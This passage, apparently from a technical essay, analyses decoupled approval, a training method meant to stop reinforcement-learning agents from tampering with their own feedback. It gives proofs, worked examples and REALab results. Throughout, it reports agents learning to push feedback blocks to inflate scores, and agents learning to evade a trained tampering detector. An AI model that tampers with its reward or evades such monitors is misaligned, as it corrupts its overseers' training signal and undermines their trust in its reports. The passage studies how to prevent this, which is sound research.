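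A model that combines labels from different times can misrank actions if the reference point moves between them. Suppose a trainer scores the apple-collecting avatar's actions by their advantage. At first the avatar almost always stands still, so if it otherwise behaves well, turning left scores about 10 − 5 = +5. Later it almost always walks to the apple, which scores about 12 − 12 = 0. A model trained on both labels would rank turning left above walking to the apple, even though walking to the apple is worth more. MacGlashan and colleagues found that TAMER could unlearn good behaviour for a similar reason. The formula with the Q-network avoids the problem by subtracting a plain average, which does not depend on how often the agent picks each action. Designers could also ask human labellers to score several actions in the same state at one sitting, so that all the scores share a reference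 point.

COACH has no such model, but its updates can still lead to sub-optimal behavior. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found this for three types of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version of COACH converges for all three.

### Keeping the model fixed or retraining it

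Uesato and colleagues trained their Q-network before they trained the agents it scored, so the agents' actions could not affect the data it learned from. But a fixed model's mistakes are permanent. If it overrates an action, training will keep making the agent more likely to take that action.

At the other extreme, Deep TAMER updated its model whenever the trainer gave a score and also every ten time steps, so the trainer could correct a mistake as soon as it affected the agent's behaviour. But a model that keeps learning also learns from any ratings the agent has corrupted, and decoupling cannot correct the resulting errors.

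ReQueST retrains its model several times but finishes retraining before the agent enters the real environment. The user can therefore correct the model's mistakes while the agent has no opportunity to influence her. This protection ends if the designers collect more labels later, and the user can correct only mistakes that show up in the simulation.

### Actions the data rarely contains

Deep TAMER's network had a separate output for each action, and the algorithm corrected only the output for the action the agent had taken. Predictions for other actions changed only because all the outputs shared earlier layers. This did little harm to an agent that always took the action with the highest prediction. If the model overrated an untried action, the agent would soon try it and the trainer would rate it lower, but an underrated action could go untried for much longer.

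Decoupled approval with a fixed model has no such correction. When the model overrates an action, each query about it makes the policy more likely to choose it, and the model's score for the action stays the same however badly it turns out. Early in training, when the policy is still close to random, queries also cover many actions that a competent agent would never take. A model trained only on good behaviour would have to extrapolate to score them.

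Random data alone does not solve this. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips in the apple world showed the agent eating an apple. When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the reward curves with simple good, neutral and unsafe labels, the agent struggled to eat even one apple. The curves worked better because they rose as the agent came closer to an apple, so many more clips contained useful information. The researchers also had to program a bonus for eating, since the curves alone would have rewarded an agent for standing next to an apple.

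Gradual scores help less when an action goes wrong suddenly. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe state is very close to one in which the cup breaks. Designers can search for such cases. In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues found that performance suffered most when they left out the sequences with the lowest predicted reward, because the car rarely left the road in ordinary data. Designers could search for tampering in the same way, but they would find only the forms that the simulation can produce and the labeller can recognise.

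## Updating the policy from the model's answers

An approval model's scores change the agent's behaviour only through a learning rule, which uses each score to adjust the policy slightly. Uesato and colleagues adapted two standard learning rules to decoupled approval. *Decoupled approval policy gradients* (DA-PG) adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. *Decoupled approval Q-learning* (DA-QL) estimates the approval of each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Both work the same way whether a person or a trained model gives the scores. DA-QL also needs a correction to the size of its updates. Without it, an agent can learn to tamper even though it draws its query actions separately.

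### Decoupled policy gradients

In a policy-gradient method, a list of adjustable numbers θ determines the policy's probability π(k | s) of taking action k in state s. One step of DA-PG runs as follows.

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws a taken action a and a query action k from π, independently of each other.
3. It carries out a, which moves the world to s′. The learning algorithm then reads the observed approval d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
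4. The algorithm adds α × d̃ × ∇ log π(k | s) to θ, where α is a small learning rate.

The gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction of change in θ that raises k's probability fastest. Statisticians call it the *score function*, which is unrelated to approval scores. Step 4 makes k more probable if its approval score is positive and less probable if the score is negative.

If the agent set k equal to a in step 2, this would be the ordinary policy gradient with approval in place of reward. A designer with an existing policy-gradient agent therefore has little to change.

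### Why the corruption cancels on average

With additive query-independent corruption, the observed approval is δ(s, k) + b(s′). Uesato and colleagues prove that the average DA-PG update is then the same as it would be with no corruption at all. The average covers all the actions and queries that the current policy might draw in state s, and it splits into two terms:

E[(δ(s, k) + b(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′) ∇ log π(k | s)]

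The term with δ is the uncorrupted update, so the proof only has to show that the term with b(s′) is zero. The new state s′ depends on s and on the taken action, and the agent drew k independently of the taken action. The average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages, so

E[b(s′) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[b(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The average score function is always zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the calculation line by line, using the fact that ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π:

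Σₖ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = Σₖ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σₖ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total cannot change when θ changes. The formula therefore multiplies the average offset by zero, however large the offset is.

This argument requires independence, so it fails under coupled approval. There, b(s′) and the score function both depend on a, so the average of their product does not split into the product of their averages.

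An agent that prefers one action asks about it more often, so that action gets most of the corrupted scores. The corruption still cancels on average because each of those scores moves θ less. Suppose a policy has two actions and a single parameter, and picks one action 90 per cent of the time. The score function is 0.1 for the common action and −0.9 for the rare one. An offset of 10 adds 1 to the update in 90 per cent of steps and subtracts 9 in the other 10 per cent, which averages to zero. Rohin Shah's explanation in the Alignment Newsletter, that a corrupted update is equally likely to affect every action, is roughly right but leaves out this difference in frequency.

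Policy-gradient methods rely on the same algebra. To reduce noise, they usually subtract a *baseline*, such as the typical score in that state, from every score. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the baseline may even be random, provided it is independent of the action whose probability the update changes. Under decoupled approval, query-independent corruption acts like a badly chosen random baseline, leaving the average update unchanged but making individual updates noisier.

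### A worked example

Uesato and colleagues tested their algorithms on a very small problem with two actions, here called "work" and "tamper". The evaluator's approval is 1 for work and 0 for tamper. Tampering leads to a state where every score is 10 points too high, while working leads to a state with no corruption. The updates below are hand calculations from these numbers, not experimental results.

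Let p be the probability of tampering and θ its *logit*, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Raising θ makes tampering more likely. The score function is 1 − p for the tamper action and −p for the work action. If p is 0.5, these are +0.5 and −0.5.

Under coupled approval, the agent tampers half the time and works the other half. When it tampers, it gets a score of 0 + 10 = 10, which changes θ by 10 × 0.5 = +5 before the learning rate scales it down. When it works, it gets a score of 1, which changes θ by 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The average change is +2.25, so training makes tampering more likely.

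Under decoupled approval, there are four equally likely cases.

| Taken action | Query action | Observed score | Change to θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

The average is −0.25, which is also what uncorrupted scores would give. For any other value of p, the average change is +9p(1 − p) under coupled approval and −p(1 − p) under decoupled approval. Unless the policy already takes the same action every time, coupled training makes tampering more likely on average, while decoupled training makes it less likely.

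### The cost in noise

The decoupled updates in the table range from −5.5 to +5, with an average of −0.25 and a standard deviation of about 3.7. The average of n independent samples has a standard error of 3.7/√n, so roughly 880 samples are needed for the expected value to lie two standard errors from zero. With uncorrupted scores, four samples would be enough. Coupled approval reaches the same threshold in about six samples, but its expected update points in the wrong direction.

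The required number of samples grows roughly with the square of the offset. If tampering added 100 points instead of 10, it would take about 81,000 samples. Decoupling removes the incentive to tamper, but an agent that tampers often during training still slows its own learning.

Subtracting a baseline of 5.5, the average observed score, reduces the standard deviation to 2.5 and the number of samples to 400. A better baseline would also depend on the action the agent has just taken. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) considers policies that draw several parts of an action independently, such as the movements of different joints. The baseline for one part can depend on the other parts without biasing the average update. The taken and query actions in DA-PG are independent in the same way, so the baseline could be 10.5 after tampering and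 0.5 after working. Every row of the table would then give the same change, −0.25, so the update would have no noise.

This works out unusually neatly because the example has two equally likely actions and a fixed offset. In practice, the algorithm would have to learn the baseline, and the offset could vary even after the same action. Uesato and colleagues did not try it, and their policy-gradient agents in the 3D experiments used a baseline that did not depend on the action taken.

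With a trained approval model there is another option, which is to ask about every available action at every step. All the scores pass through the same state s′, so they all carry the same offset. If the algorithm weights each score by ∇π(k | s), the offset cancels within a single step:

Σₖ (δ(s, k) + b(s′)) ∇π(k | s) = Σₖ δ(s, k) ∇π(k | s)

When there are too many actions to score, the agent could draw several queries and subtract the average of the other scores from each one. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* describes this leave-one-out baseline for ordinary rewards. In decoupled approval, it would remove a shared offset exactly. Both methods assume, as the original proof does, that the offset is the same for every query.

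### How far the proof for DA-PG reaches

The proof covers the average update for one policy in one state. It holds for any differentiable policy, including a neural network, but it does not show that training will end with a good policy.

Uesato and colleagues also define a stronger property, *aligned update incentives*, under which the average update never lowers expected approval in any state. They prove that it holds for a policy with a single parameter that sets the mix between two fixed experts. If one expert earns more true approval than the other in a given state, the average update there shifts the mix towards that expert. The property isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because a parameter change that improves its behaviour in one state can worsen it in another.

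The known convergence results for ordinary policy gradients also apply to DA-PG. Under standard conditions the gradient shrinks to zero, but the policy may settle at a suboptimal local optimum. DA-PG is guaranteed to reach the best policy only in special cases where no such optima exist.

The proof also assumes the plain update in step 4. The agents in the 3D experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a variant that ignores an update once the action's probability has moved too far in the direction the score pushes it. That direction depends on whether the score is above or below the baseline, and a large offset can move a score from below to above. The corruption then affects which updates PPO ignores, so it no longer cancels exactly.

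### Decoupled Q-learning

DA-QL keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, k) for each action k in each state s. These estimates are of the approval score only, while the evaluator's Q-values predict future rewards.

Both of its policies are *ε-greedy*, meaning they pick a random action with probability ε and otherwise pick the action with the highest estimate. One step runs as follows.

1. The agent observes the state s, which it has now visited M(s) times.
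2. It draws the taken action a from an ε-greedy policy with ε = 1/M(s).
3. It independently draws the query action k from another ε-greedy policy. Here ε also starts at 1/M(s), but never falls below α₀ times the number of actions, where α₀ is a small constant.
4. It carries out a, and the learning algorithm reads the observed approval d̃.
5. The algorithm replaces Q(s, k) with (1 − α) Q(s, k) + α d̃. The learning rate α is α₀ / (M(s) × π_K(k | s)), where π_K(k | s) is the probability with which the agent drew k.

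The division by π_K(k | s) is the *importance sampling correction*. If the agent asks about working 95 per cent of the time and about tampering 5 per cent of the time, each update to the tampering estimate uses a learning rate 19 times that of an update to the working estimate. Tampering updates are also 19 times rarer, so the average learning rate over time is the same for both.

The two exploration rates let the agent ask about actions it has almost stopped taking. The agent takes random actions less often as M(s) grows, but it keeps making random queries at a fixed minimum rate. An agent that has learned not to tamper can therefore keep checking how the evaluator would score tampering without doing it.

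### What DA-QL converges to

In any visit to state s, the agent asks about k with probability π_K(k | s) and then uses a learning rate of α₀ / (M(s) × π_K(k | s)). Multiplying the two gives α₀ / M(s), which is the same for every action. The average change to an estimate is therefore

E[change in Q(s, k)] = (α₀ / M(s)) × (δ(s, k) − Q(s, k) + E[b(s′)])

The average offset E[b(s′)] shifts all the estimates for that state by the same amount. It cancels when one action's estimate is subtracted from another's, so the difference between the two estimates moves towards the difference in true approval.

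From this, Uesato and colleagues prove that Q(s, k) − Q(s, k′) converges to δ(s, k) − δ(s, k′) with probability 1. The estimates can all be too high, but they end up ranking the actions as the evaluator does. The proof uses a general theorem from *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993), which also covers ordinary Q-learning.

The result holds only when the states and actions are finite in number and each state-action pair has its own table entry, so it does not cover neural networks. The corruption must also shift every answer by the same amount. The learning rates must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, and α₀ / M(s) meets this condition if the agent keeps returning to every state. Uesato and colleagues do not state that the agent must keep returning, but their proof sums the learning rates over infinitely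 many visits. If a tampering action led somewhere the agent could never leave, the agent's estimates for the states it could no longer reach might stay wrong.

### How a changing policy can bring tampering back

The importance sampling correction is needed even though the agent draws the action it asks about independently of the action it takes. The two draws are independent only for a given policy, and the policy changes during training. When the policy makes tampering more likely, the agent both takes and asks about the tamper action more often. Over the whole of training, queries about tampering therefore tend to coincide with corrupted scores, even though they do not cause the corruption. This is *confounding*, with the policy as the common cause of the queries and the corruption.

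Suppose the two-action agent tampers 90 per cent of the time during one half of its training and 10 per cent of the time during the other. In each half, its queries follow the same probabilities as its actions. The averages below are again hand calculations.

| Query action | Average score while tampering 90% of the time | Average score while tampering 10% of the time | Average over all queries | Average with both phases counting equally |
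|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Tamper | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 5 |

Work leads tampering by one point within each phase. But over all queries, tampering leads by 5.4 points, because 90 per cent of the queries about tampering come from the phase with high corruption and 90 per cent of the queries about work come from the other phase. The importance sampling correction gives rare queries more weight, which brings the comparison close to the last column, where work again leads by one point.

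Uesato and colleagues saw this happen when they ran DA-QL without the correction. While the agent was mostly tampering, its rare queries about work returned scores of about 11, and the estimate for work slowly rose. Once that estimate exceeded the one for tampering, the agent began to work. The corruption then stopped, queries about work returned only 1, and the estimate for work fell sharply. The estimate for tampering was soon the higher one again, and it remained so on almost every step.

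DA-PG does not need a separate correction because its score function, ∇π/π, already divides by the query action's probability.

### Earlier forms of the correction and the confounding

The correction addresses a known weakness of Q-learning. An ordinary Q-learning agent updates an action's value only when it takes that action, so values for rare actions change slowly. Abdallah and Kaisers (2016) call this *policy bias* in *Addressing Environment Non-Stationarity by Repeating Q-learning Updates*, and point out that it would disappear if the agent could see the reward for every action at every step. An approval model that scored every action at each step would come close to this. DA-QL would then need no correction, since it could update every estimate at the same pace and with the same offset.

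Researchers had already tried dividing the learning rate by the action's probability, but the rate then grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. One earlier method, Frequency Adjusted Q-learning, therefore caps the rate, but this brings back the bias for the rarest actions, which need the correction most. Abdallah and Kaisers instead repeat the update, so that an action with a 10 per cent probability gets ten updates each time the agent takes it. In practice they replace the repeats with a single update whose learning rate is 1 − (1 − α)^(1/π), which stays below 1.

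DA-QL solves the problem by keeping the probability of a query at or above α₀. To do the same, an ordinary Q-learning agent would have to keep taking actions it had learned were bad, whereas a decoupled agent can ask about those actions without taking them.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports similar confounding in a myopic agent that made no separate queries. The agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect in a game against its past self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by one point in the next. A myopic agent should therefore defect, whatever its previous move. But the agent could not observe its previous move, and it usually repeated that move. Most of its cooperative moves therefore followed another cooperative move, and their scores included the extra point, which made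 cooperating look better than it was.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and in some runs it still did so after 50,000 steps. To get this result, the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting and scoring badly, and started the game as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it does not show that such failures are common.

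### Tests on small problems

Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on the two-action problem. They drew the starting estimates from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and recorded how often the agent's estimates favoured work over tampering.

| Algorithm | Runs in which work was favoured on more than 80% of steps |
|---|---|
| DA-QL | 98% |
| DA-QL without the correction | 15% |
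| Coupled Q-learning | 0% |
| DA-PG | 95% |
| Coupled policy gradients | 0% |

In the remaining 2 per cent of DA-QL runs, the agent still favoured work on more than half the steps. The DA-PG failures came from very unfavourable starting points, where the agent explored too little to learn, even with a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

Without the correction, the outcome depended on the starting estimates. When these favoured work, the agent rarely tampered, so little confounding developed and DA-QL often learned to work. Coupled Q-learning quickly turned to tampering, even starting from the same estimates. Partial decoupling can therefore help when tampering is already unlikely, for example because the designers have made it difficult.

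In a larger test, Uesato and colleagues compared DA-PG with coupled policy gradients on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and four actions. They first trained a Q-learning agent on an uncorrupted version of each problem and used it as the approval model. They then gave every state a random offset, on a larger scale than the rewards. An agent succeeded if it earned more than 80 per cent of the true reward that the Q-learning agent had earned.

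DA-PG succeeded on all 1,000 problems, while coupled policy gradients succeeded on 35 per cent. On average, the coupled agents received higher observed approval and lower true approval, as the theory predicts when training reinforces corruption. They probably succeeded on problems where the offsets happened to favour good actions or were similar across actions.

Both tests were designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions. Each state had a fixed offset, the agents could revisit the states, and the evaluators gave accurate scores. The results are good evidence that the algorithms work as the mathematics implies, and that the importance sampling correction matters in practice. They provide little evidence about corruption that favours particular queries, or about approval models that make mistakes.

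### Choosing between agents by their scores

Decoupling protects only the update rule, but designers often choose between agents in other ways, such as training several with different settings and keeping the one with the highest average observed score. In the two-action problem, an agent that always tampers averages an observed score of 10, while one that always works averages 1. Choosing by observed score would therefore select the tampering agent, even if DA-PG had trained both.

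Krueger and colleagues studied an automated version of this, population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. In their game, myopic learners almost always defected when trained alone, as intended. When population-based training selected among large groups of them, they often cooperated, because selection favoured learners benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

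The researchers' remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment after every step, so that each one faces the consequences of another's actions. This greatly reduced the unwanted cooperation and eliminated the Q-learning agent's failures. But it did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training still produced larger shifts in users' interests. For decoupled approval, a simpler precaution is to compare finished agents on scores they could not have corrupted, such as an approval model's scores for recorded actions, computed on a separate machine.

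## Testing for tampering in a 3D environment

The small test problems gave every state a fixed offset by design. Uesato and colleagues also tested whether decoupling would help neural-network agents that see through a camera and must discover for themselves how to corrupt their feedback. They used REALab, a simulated 3D environment that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering.

### Feedback stored in blocks

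REALab sends feedback to the learning algorithm through *registers*, objects inside the simulated world that store a number as a physical property. In these experiments, each register consists of a base block and an offset block, and the distance between them encodes the number. The feedback function writes a score by setting this distance, which the learning algorithm then reads. If the agent's avatar pushes, carries or throws a block, the algorithm may read a different score from the one the feedback function wrote.

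Moving the offset block corrupts only the next reading, because each new score puts that block in a new position, but moving the base block corrupts every later reading in the episode. If a push moves the base block 12 units further from the offset block, a true score of 3 is then read as 15, and a later score of −1 is read as 11.

With ordinary discounting, all those later gains count in favour of the push, whereas a myopic agent counts only the gain at the step in which it pushes.

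### The Unlock Door task

The main task, Unlock Door, takes place in a large room where the avatar collects apples within a fixed time. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple, worth 10, lies behind a locked door that opens when the avatar stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first and then go to the sensor.

Uesato and colleagues based their Q-learning agents on R2D2, a deep Q-learning method whose network has a memory of earlier images, and their policy-gradient agents on PPO. All the approval agents used a discount factor of zero and received their scores from the same pretrained Q-network. They trained for eight hours, or about 100 million steps, with 80 copies of each agent acting in parallel. The standard agent, which received the true reward through the blocks and used ordinary discounting, trained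 for 24 hours. For comparison, another agent received the true reward without it passing through the blocks.

The researchers trained each agent from two random starting points, or *seeds*, then fixed its network and averaged its behaviour over 5,000 episodes. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any moment. The table below shows the true return, calculated from the apples the avatar actually collected.

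| Agent | Feedback during training | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure reward | Reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard RL | Reward, through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Coupled Q-learning | Approval, through the blocks | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without correction | Approval, through the blocks | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | Approval, through the blocks | 12% | 11.9 |
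| Coupled policy gradient | Approval, through the blocks | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | Approval, through the blocks | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with detector | Reward minus a penalty, through the blocks | 84% | 1.2 |
| Secure reward with detector | Reward minus a penalty, bypassing the blocks | 2% | 14.4 |
| Offline imitation | Demonstrations, bypassing the blocks | 8% | 14.0 |
| DAgger (imitation) | Demonstrations, bypassing the blocks | 8% | 14.0 |

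An agent would earn a return of 14.8 by collecting the large apple and nearly five small ones. The standard agent earned only about as much per episode as one small apple is worth. It had learned to move the blocks instead, and the returns it observed were roughly 300 times larger than those in the secure version of the task. Its tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points across three seeds, and Uesato and colleagues think the size of the observed returns made its training unstable. The figure of 78 per cent is therefore imprecise, but it is so far above the others that the conclusion hardly depends on its exact value. A standard deep reinforcement-learning agent that can reach its own feedback will learn to tamper with it, at least when tampering is as simple as pushing a block.

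### Why the baseline is 6 per cent

The secure-reward agent gained nothing from moving the blocks, since its reward did not pass through them. It still moved one far enough to count in 6 per cent of episodes, presumably by running into it on the way to an apple. An agent would get below that rate only if its training rewarded it for steering around the blocks. The approver was tampering-agnostic, so its scores gave the decoupled agents no such reward. At best, decoupling could be expected to reduce their tampering to the accidental level, which fits Kumar and colleagues' definition of tampering as corruption beyond that of a baseline agent. DA-PG reached this level, at 6 per cent.

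DA-QL tampered twice as often as the baseline. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah suggested that this could be noise. The number of evaluation episodes can't explain the gap, because a rate of 12 per cent measured over 5,000 episodes has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The difference between seeds was also small, at under 3 percentage points, though two runs are too few to estimate it well. Uesato and colleagues also suggest that the importance sampling correction may work less well with a neural network than with the tables for which they proved it.

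Episode length may matter too. The large apple ends the episode, so an agent that often misses it spends longer in the room and has more time to bump into a block. DA-QL's lower return suggests that it missed the large apple more often than the secure-reward agent did. Without figures for episode length, we can't tell how much of the extra 6 points came from longer episodes.

A later experiment had a similar problem with its measure of tampering. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gave agents an extra action that reset an internal signal they were trained on, and labelled them as tampering if they typically used it more than once per episode. That threshold was easy to exceed in long, failing episodes. Towards the end of training, the agents used the action on 7.9 per cent of steps, less than the 14.3 per cent expected from random choice. The paper therefore relied mainly on the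 drop in task success, from 20 of 20 training runs without the extra action to 4 of 20 with it.

The threshold of 10 in Unlock Door also fails to distinguish a bump that spoils one reading from a push that spoils every reading until the end of the episode. It misses smaller shifts too, although the large apple is worth only 10 points and the approval scores of two ordinary actions probably differ by much less. A shift of 5 could therefore change what training reinforces without appearing in the tampering column. The return column is a partial check, because an agent that spent its time making small shifts would collect fewer apples.

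### How much decoupling added

Most of the drop in tampering came with coupled approval, before any decoupling. Among the Q-learning agents, the tampering rate fell from 78 per cent for the standard agent to 26 per cent with coupled approval, then to 19 per cent with independent queries and 12 per cent with the importance sampling correction. Coupled approval accounts for 52 of the 66 percentage points. For policy gradients, it accounts for 60 of 72 points, but that comparison also includes a change of learning rule because the standard agent used Q-learning.

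Myopia may not explain the whole of the first drop. Going from standard training to coupled approval set the discount factor to zero and replaced the reward with scores from a network that had already learned the task. No agent received only one of these changes. An agent trained on approval with ordinary discounting would have helped to separate their effects, but the experiment did not include one. In theory, such an agent should tamper heavily, because a shifted base block would keep raising its scores.

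The agents' behaviour suggests that myopia mattered. The coupled agents tampered only with registers they came across while gathering apples, throwing one to get a high score and then returning to the task. In the researchers' recordings, the DA-QL agent walked past the registers without using them.

Decoupling looks more important when tampering is measured relative to the accidental level, which is the secure-reward agent's rate. Coupled Q-learning was 20 points above that baseline, and decoupling with the correction removed 14 of those points. The coupled policy gradient was 12 points above it, and decoupling removed all 12. These figures are the relevant ones for a designer who already uses myopic approval and is deciding whether to add independent queries.

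It is less clear that decoupled approval improves task performance. DA-QL earned 2.4 points more than coupled Q-learning, which is a clear improvement because returns varied by less than 1 point between seeds. DA-PG earned only 0.3 points more than its coupled counterpart, too small a difference to count as evidence. Coupled policy gradients could apparently tamper in nearly a fifth of episodes and still collect almost all the apples. On returns alone, that agent would look better than DA-QL, even though it tampered more.

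The difference between the two safeguards also depends on how close the registers are to the apples, so Uesato and colleagues caution against generalising from their result.

### Training a network to detect tampering

A designer could also use a trained model to detect and penalise tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples of tampering and normal behaviour from standard and secure-reward agents. They then trained new agents on the true reward minus a penalty proportional to the network's estimated probability of tampering. An agent could overwrite the penalty by continuing to tamper, so they also ended the episode whenever that probability exceeded 0.5.

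The researchers tested the detector on a standard agent whose behaviour it had not been trained on. It missed none of the episodes with tampering and fired in 98 per cent of all episodes. With feedback from the detector, the secure-reward agent's accidental tampering fell from 6 to 2 per cent, and the agent collected only slightly fewer apples. The detector ended none of that agent's episodes, so it raised no false alarms there, but it must also have missed most of the remaining accidents.

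Agents trained against the detector through the blocks still tampered in 84 per cent of episodes and earned a return of 1.2. They learned to escape the detector, but took longer to do so than the standard agent took to learn to tamper. They tampered without the detector ending the episode in 46 per cent of all episodes. The rise from 78 to 84 per cent is well within the variation between standard agents, so there is no sign that the detector made tampering worse.

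The detector's good result on the held-out agent poorly predicted how it would perform during training, because that agent had learned without a detector. The agent's tampering probably resembled the examples in the detector's training data. Once the detector becomes part of the reward, training reinforces any tampering the detector misses, and agents have 100 million steps in which to find some. The researchers could have labelled the new behaviour and retrained the detector, but the agents might then have learned to evade the new version too. Some tampering may also leave nothing clear to label, and *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) gives influence on users' preferences as an example.

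Uesato and colleagues still see two uses for detectors. A designer could combine one with decoupling, so that the penalty discourages the tampering the detector catches and decoupling removes the incentive for the tampering it misses. They did not test this combination in Unlock Door. The designer could also keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether a finished agent is safe to deploy, so that the agent gets no training signal for evading it. This helps only if the detector can still recognise the finished agent's tampering. If training removes only the tampering that the detector can catch, the agent may look as if it has stopped tampering.

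A more recent method uses a learned model to decide which experiences an agent may learn from. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) briefly train two copies of the agent, one with a new experience and one without it. They score both copies with the reward and value estimates the agent has learned so far, and discard the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each, agents using this method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while agents without it exploited flaws in the reward.

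This avoids rewarding the agent directly for a low detector reading, but training can still reinforce a harmful experience that passes the check. The method also needs some initial data without reward hacking, and its guarantee depends on how accurate its estimates are. In most of the tests, the researchers predicted what each copy would do using the simulator's true dynamics, an advantage that a designer working with people would not have.

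### What the imitation agents reveal about the blocks

Two other agents in the table learned by copying a demonstrator. The offline imitation agent watched the demonstrator act. DAgger let the learning agent choose 90 per cent of the actions during training and told it what the demonstrator would have done in each situation. Both did well, but their demonstrations bypassed the blocks, so their results should be compared with those of the secure-reward agent. When Uesato and colleagues sent the demonstrations through the blocks, returns fell to roughly half for DAgger and a quarter for offline imitation.

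They attribute most of this drop to how the registers work. A register can store the demonstrator's action as a whole number, say 3 for "turn left". If a random push has increased the distance by 2, the agent reads 5 and learns to imitate a different action for the rest of the episode. The same push raises all approval scores by 2, so the differences between them stay the same. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about imitation in general, since a different encoding might not have been affected by the push. But it does show that the most common accident in REALab produces almost exactly the corruption that decoupled approval can cancel.

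### How far the result reaches

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their registers allow only limited kinds of corruption, either a constant shift or a change to a single reading. A register made of two blocks has no equivalent of the assistant that persuades its user to value games, so Unlock Door is a favourable test for decoupling.

REALab doesn't match the theory perfectly, though. Uesato and colleagues include it among the settings where corruption may not be strictly additive and independent of the query. One possible reason is that the query action also reaches the evaluator through a register. If the avatar disturbed that register, the evaluator might score one action while the algorithm reinforced another. The agents still did well, which is mild evidence that decoupling can tolerate small departures from the assumption.

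Kumar and colleagues also had to tune the position of the registers, and a different arrangement could have made the benefit of decoupling much larger or smaller. The published table covers one arrangement of one task. Repeating the experiment with the registers at several distances from the apples would show how the benefit changes, and would be more informative than running more seeds in the same room.

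More seeds would still help. The large differences, such as 18 against 6 per cent for policy gradients, are several times the variation between runs. The 7-point differences among the Q-learning agents are less certain, particularly since they are the only evidence from the 3D world that the importance sampling correction matters. They do agree with the theory and with the 100 runs on the two-action problem, which makes them more believable.

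A more basic limit is that the agents could attack only the feedback channel. The Q-network ran outside the simulated world, where the avatar could not reach its code or stored numbers. According to Kumar and colleagues, observations reach the provider of feedback without passing through a register, so an agent could not deceive the evaluator by tampering with them. A deployed approval model would run on real computers and receive its inputs from cameras, files or people. An agent that changed those inputs could cause the model to issue a wrong score before the score entered any channel. Unlock Door does not allow this attack, so its results apply to a system whose evaluator is well protected but whose feedback can be tampered with on its way to the agent.

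### Later tests by other researchers

Literature searches found no replication of the Unlock Door experiment and no reuse of REALab since 2020, though the papers that cite it could include one. Limited access may be part of the reason. The researchers described REALab as an internal platform in the forum post announcing their papers, so an outside group would have had to rebuild the environment to check the results.

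Later work has mostly cited the two papers or built simpler tests. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) discusses decoupled approval in a theoretical survey of ways to remove unwanted incentives. Opryshko and colleagues cite REALab but ran their experiments in other environments. Farquhar and colleagues studied sensor tampering in their own gridworld, Camera Dropbox. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the main contrast they found.

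Other researchers have confirmed that standard agents tamper when they can. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained PPO agents on a signal that they could refill themselves. Although the total they could earn from it was capped, the agents exploited the signal in both tasks and did worse than agents without it. A modest penalty for each refill restored their performance on the task. That remedy requires the designer to know which action does the tampering, which the approver in Unlock Door did not know. These experiments support the 78 per cent in the first half of the result, but none of them tests the effect of independent queries. For neural-network agents in a 3D world, the evidence for that effect still comes from the group that proposed the method.

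## When the approval model is wrong

The proofs for decoupled approval assume that the evaluator's scores are accurate. Uesato and colleagues came close to meeting this assumption in Unlock Door by using a Q-network that had learned from the true reward. A model trained on a limited number of human labels will make mistakes, and decoupling leaves most of them in place because it only cancels changes made to a score on its way to the learning algorithm.

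### Errors that depend on the action

The model's score for an action k in state s is the true approval plus an error:

δ(s, k) + e(s, k)

With additive corruption, the learning algorithm receives δ(s, k) + e(s, k) + b(s′). The offset b(s′) still cancels, but the error e(s, k) depends on the query, so it remains whatever action the agent takes. Decoupled approval therefore optimises δ + e just as effectively as it would δ alone.

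The approval model's errors do damage only when they differ between actions in the same state. If the model overrates every action in a state by the same amount, that amount cancels, as the offset does.

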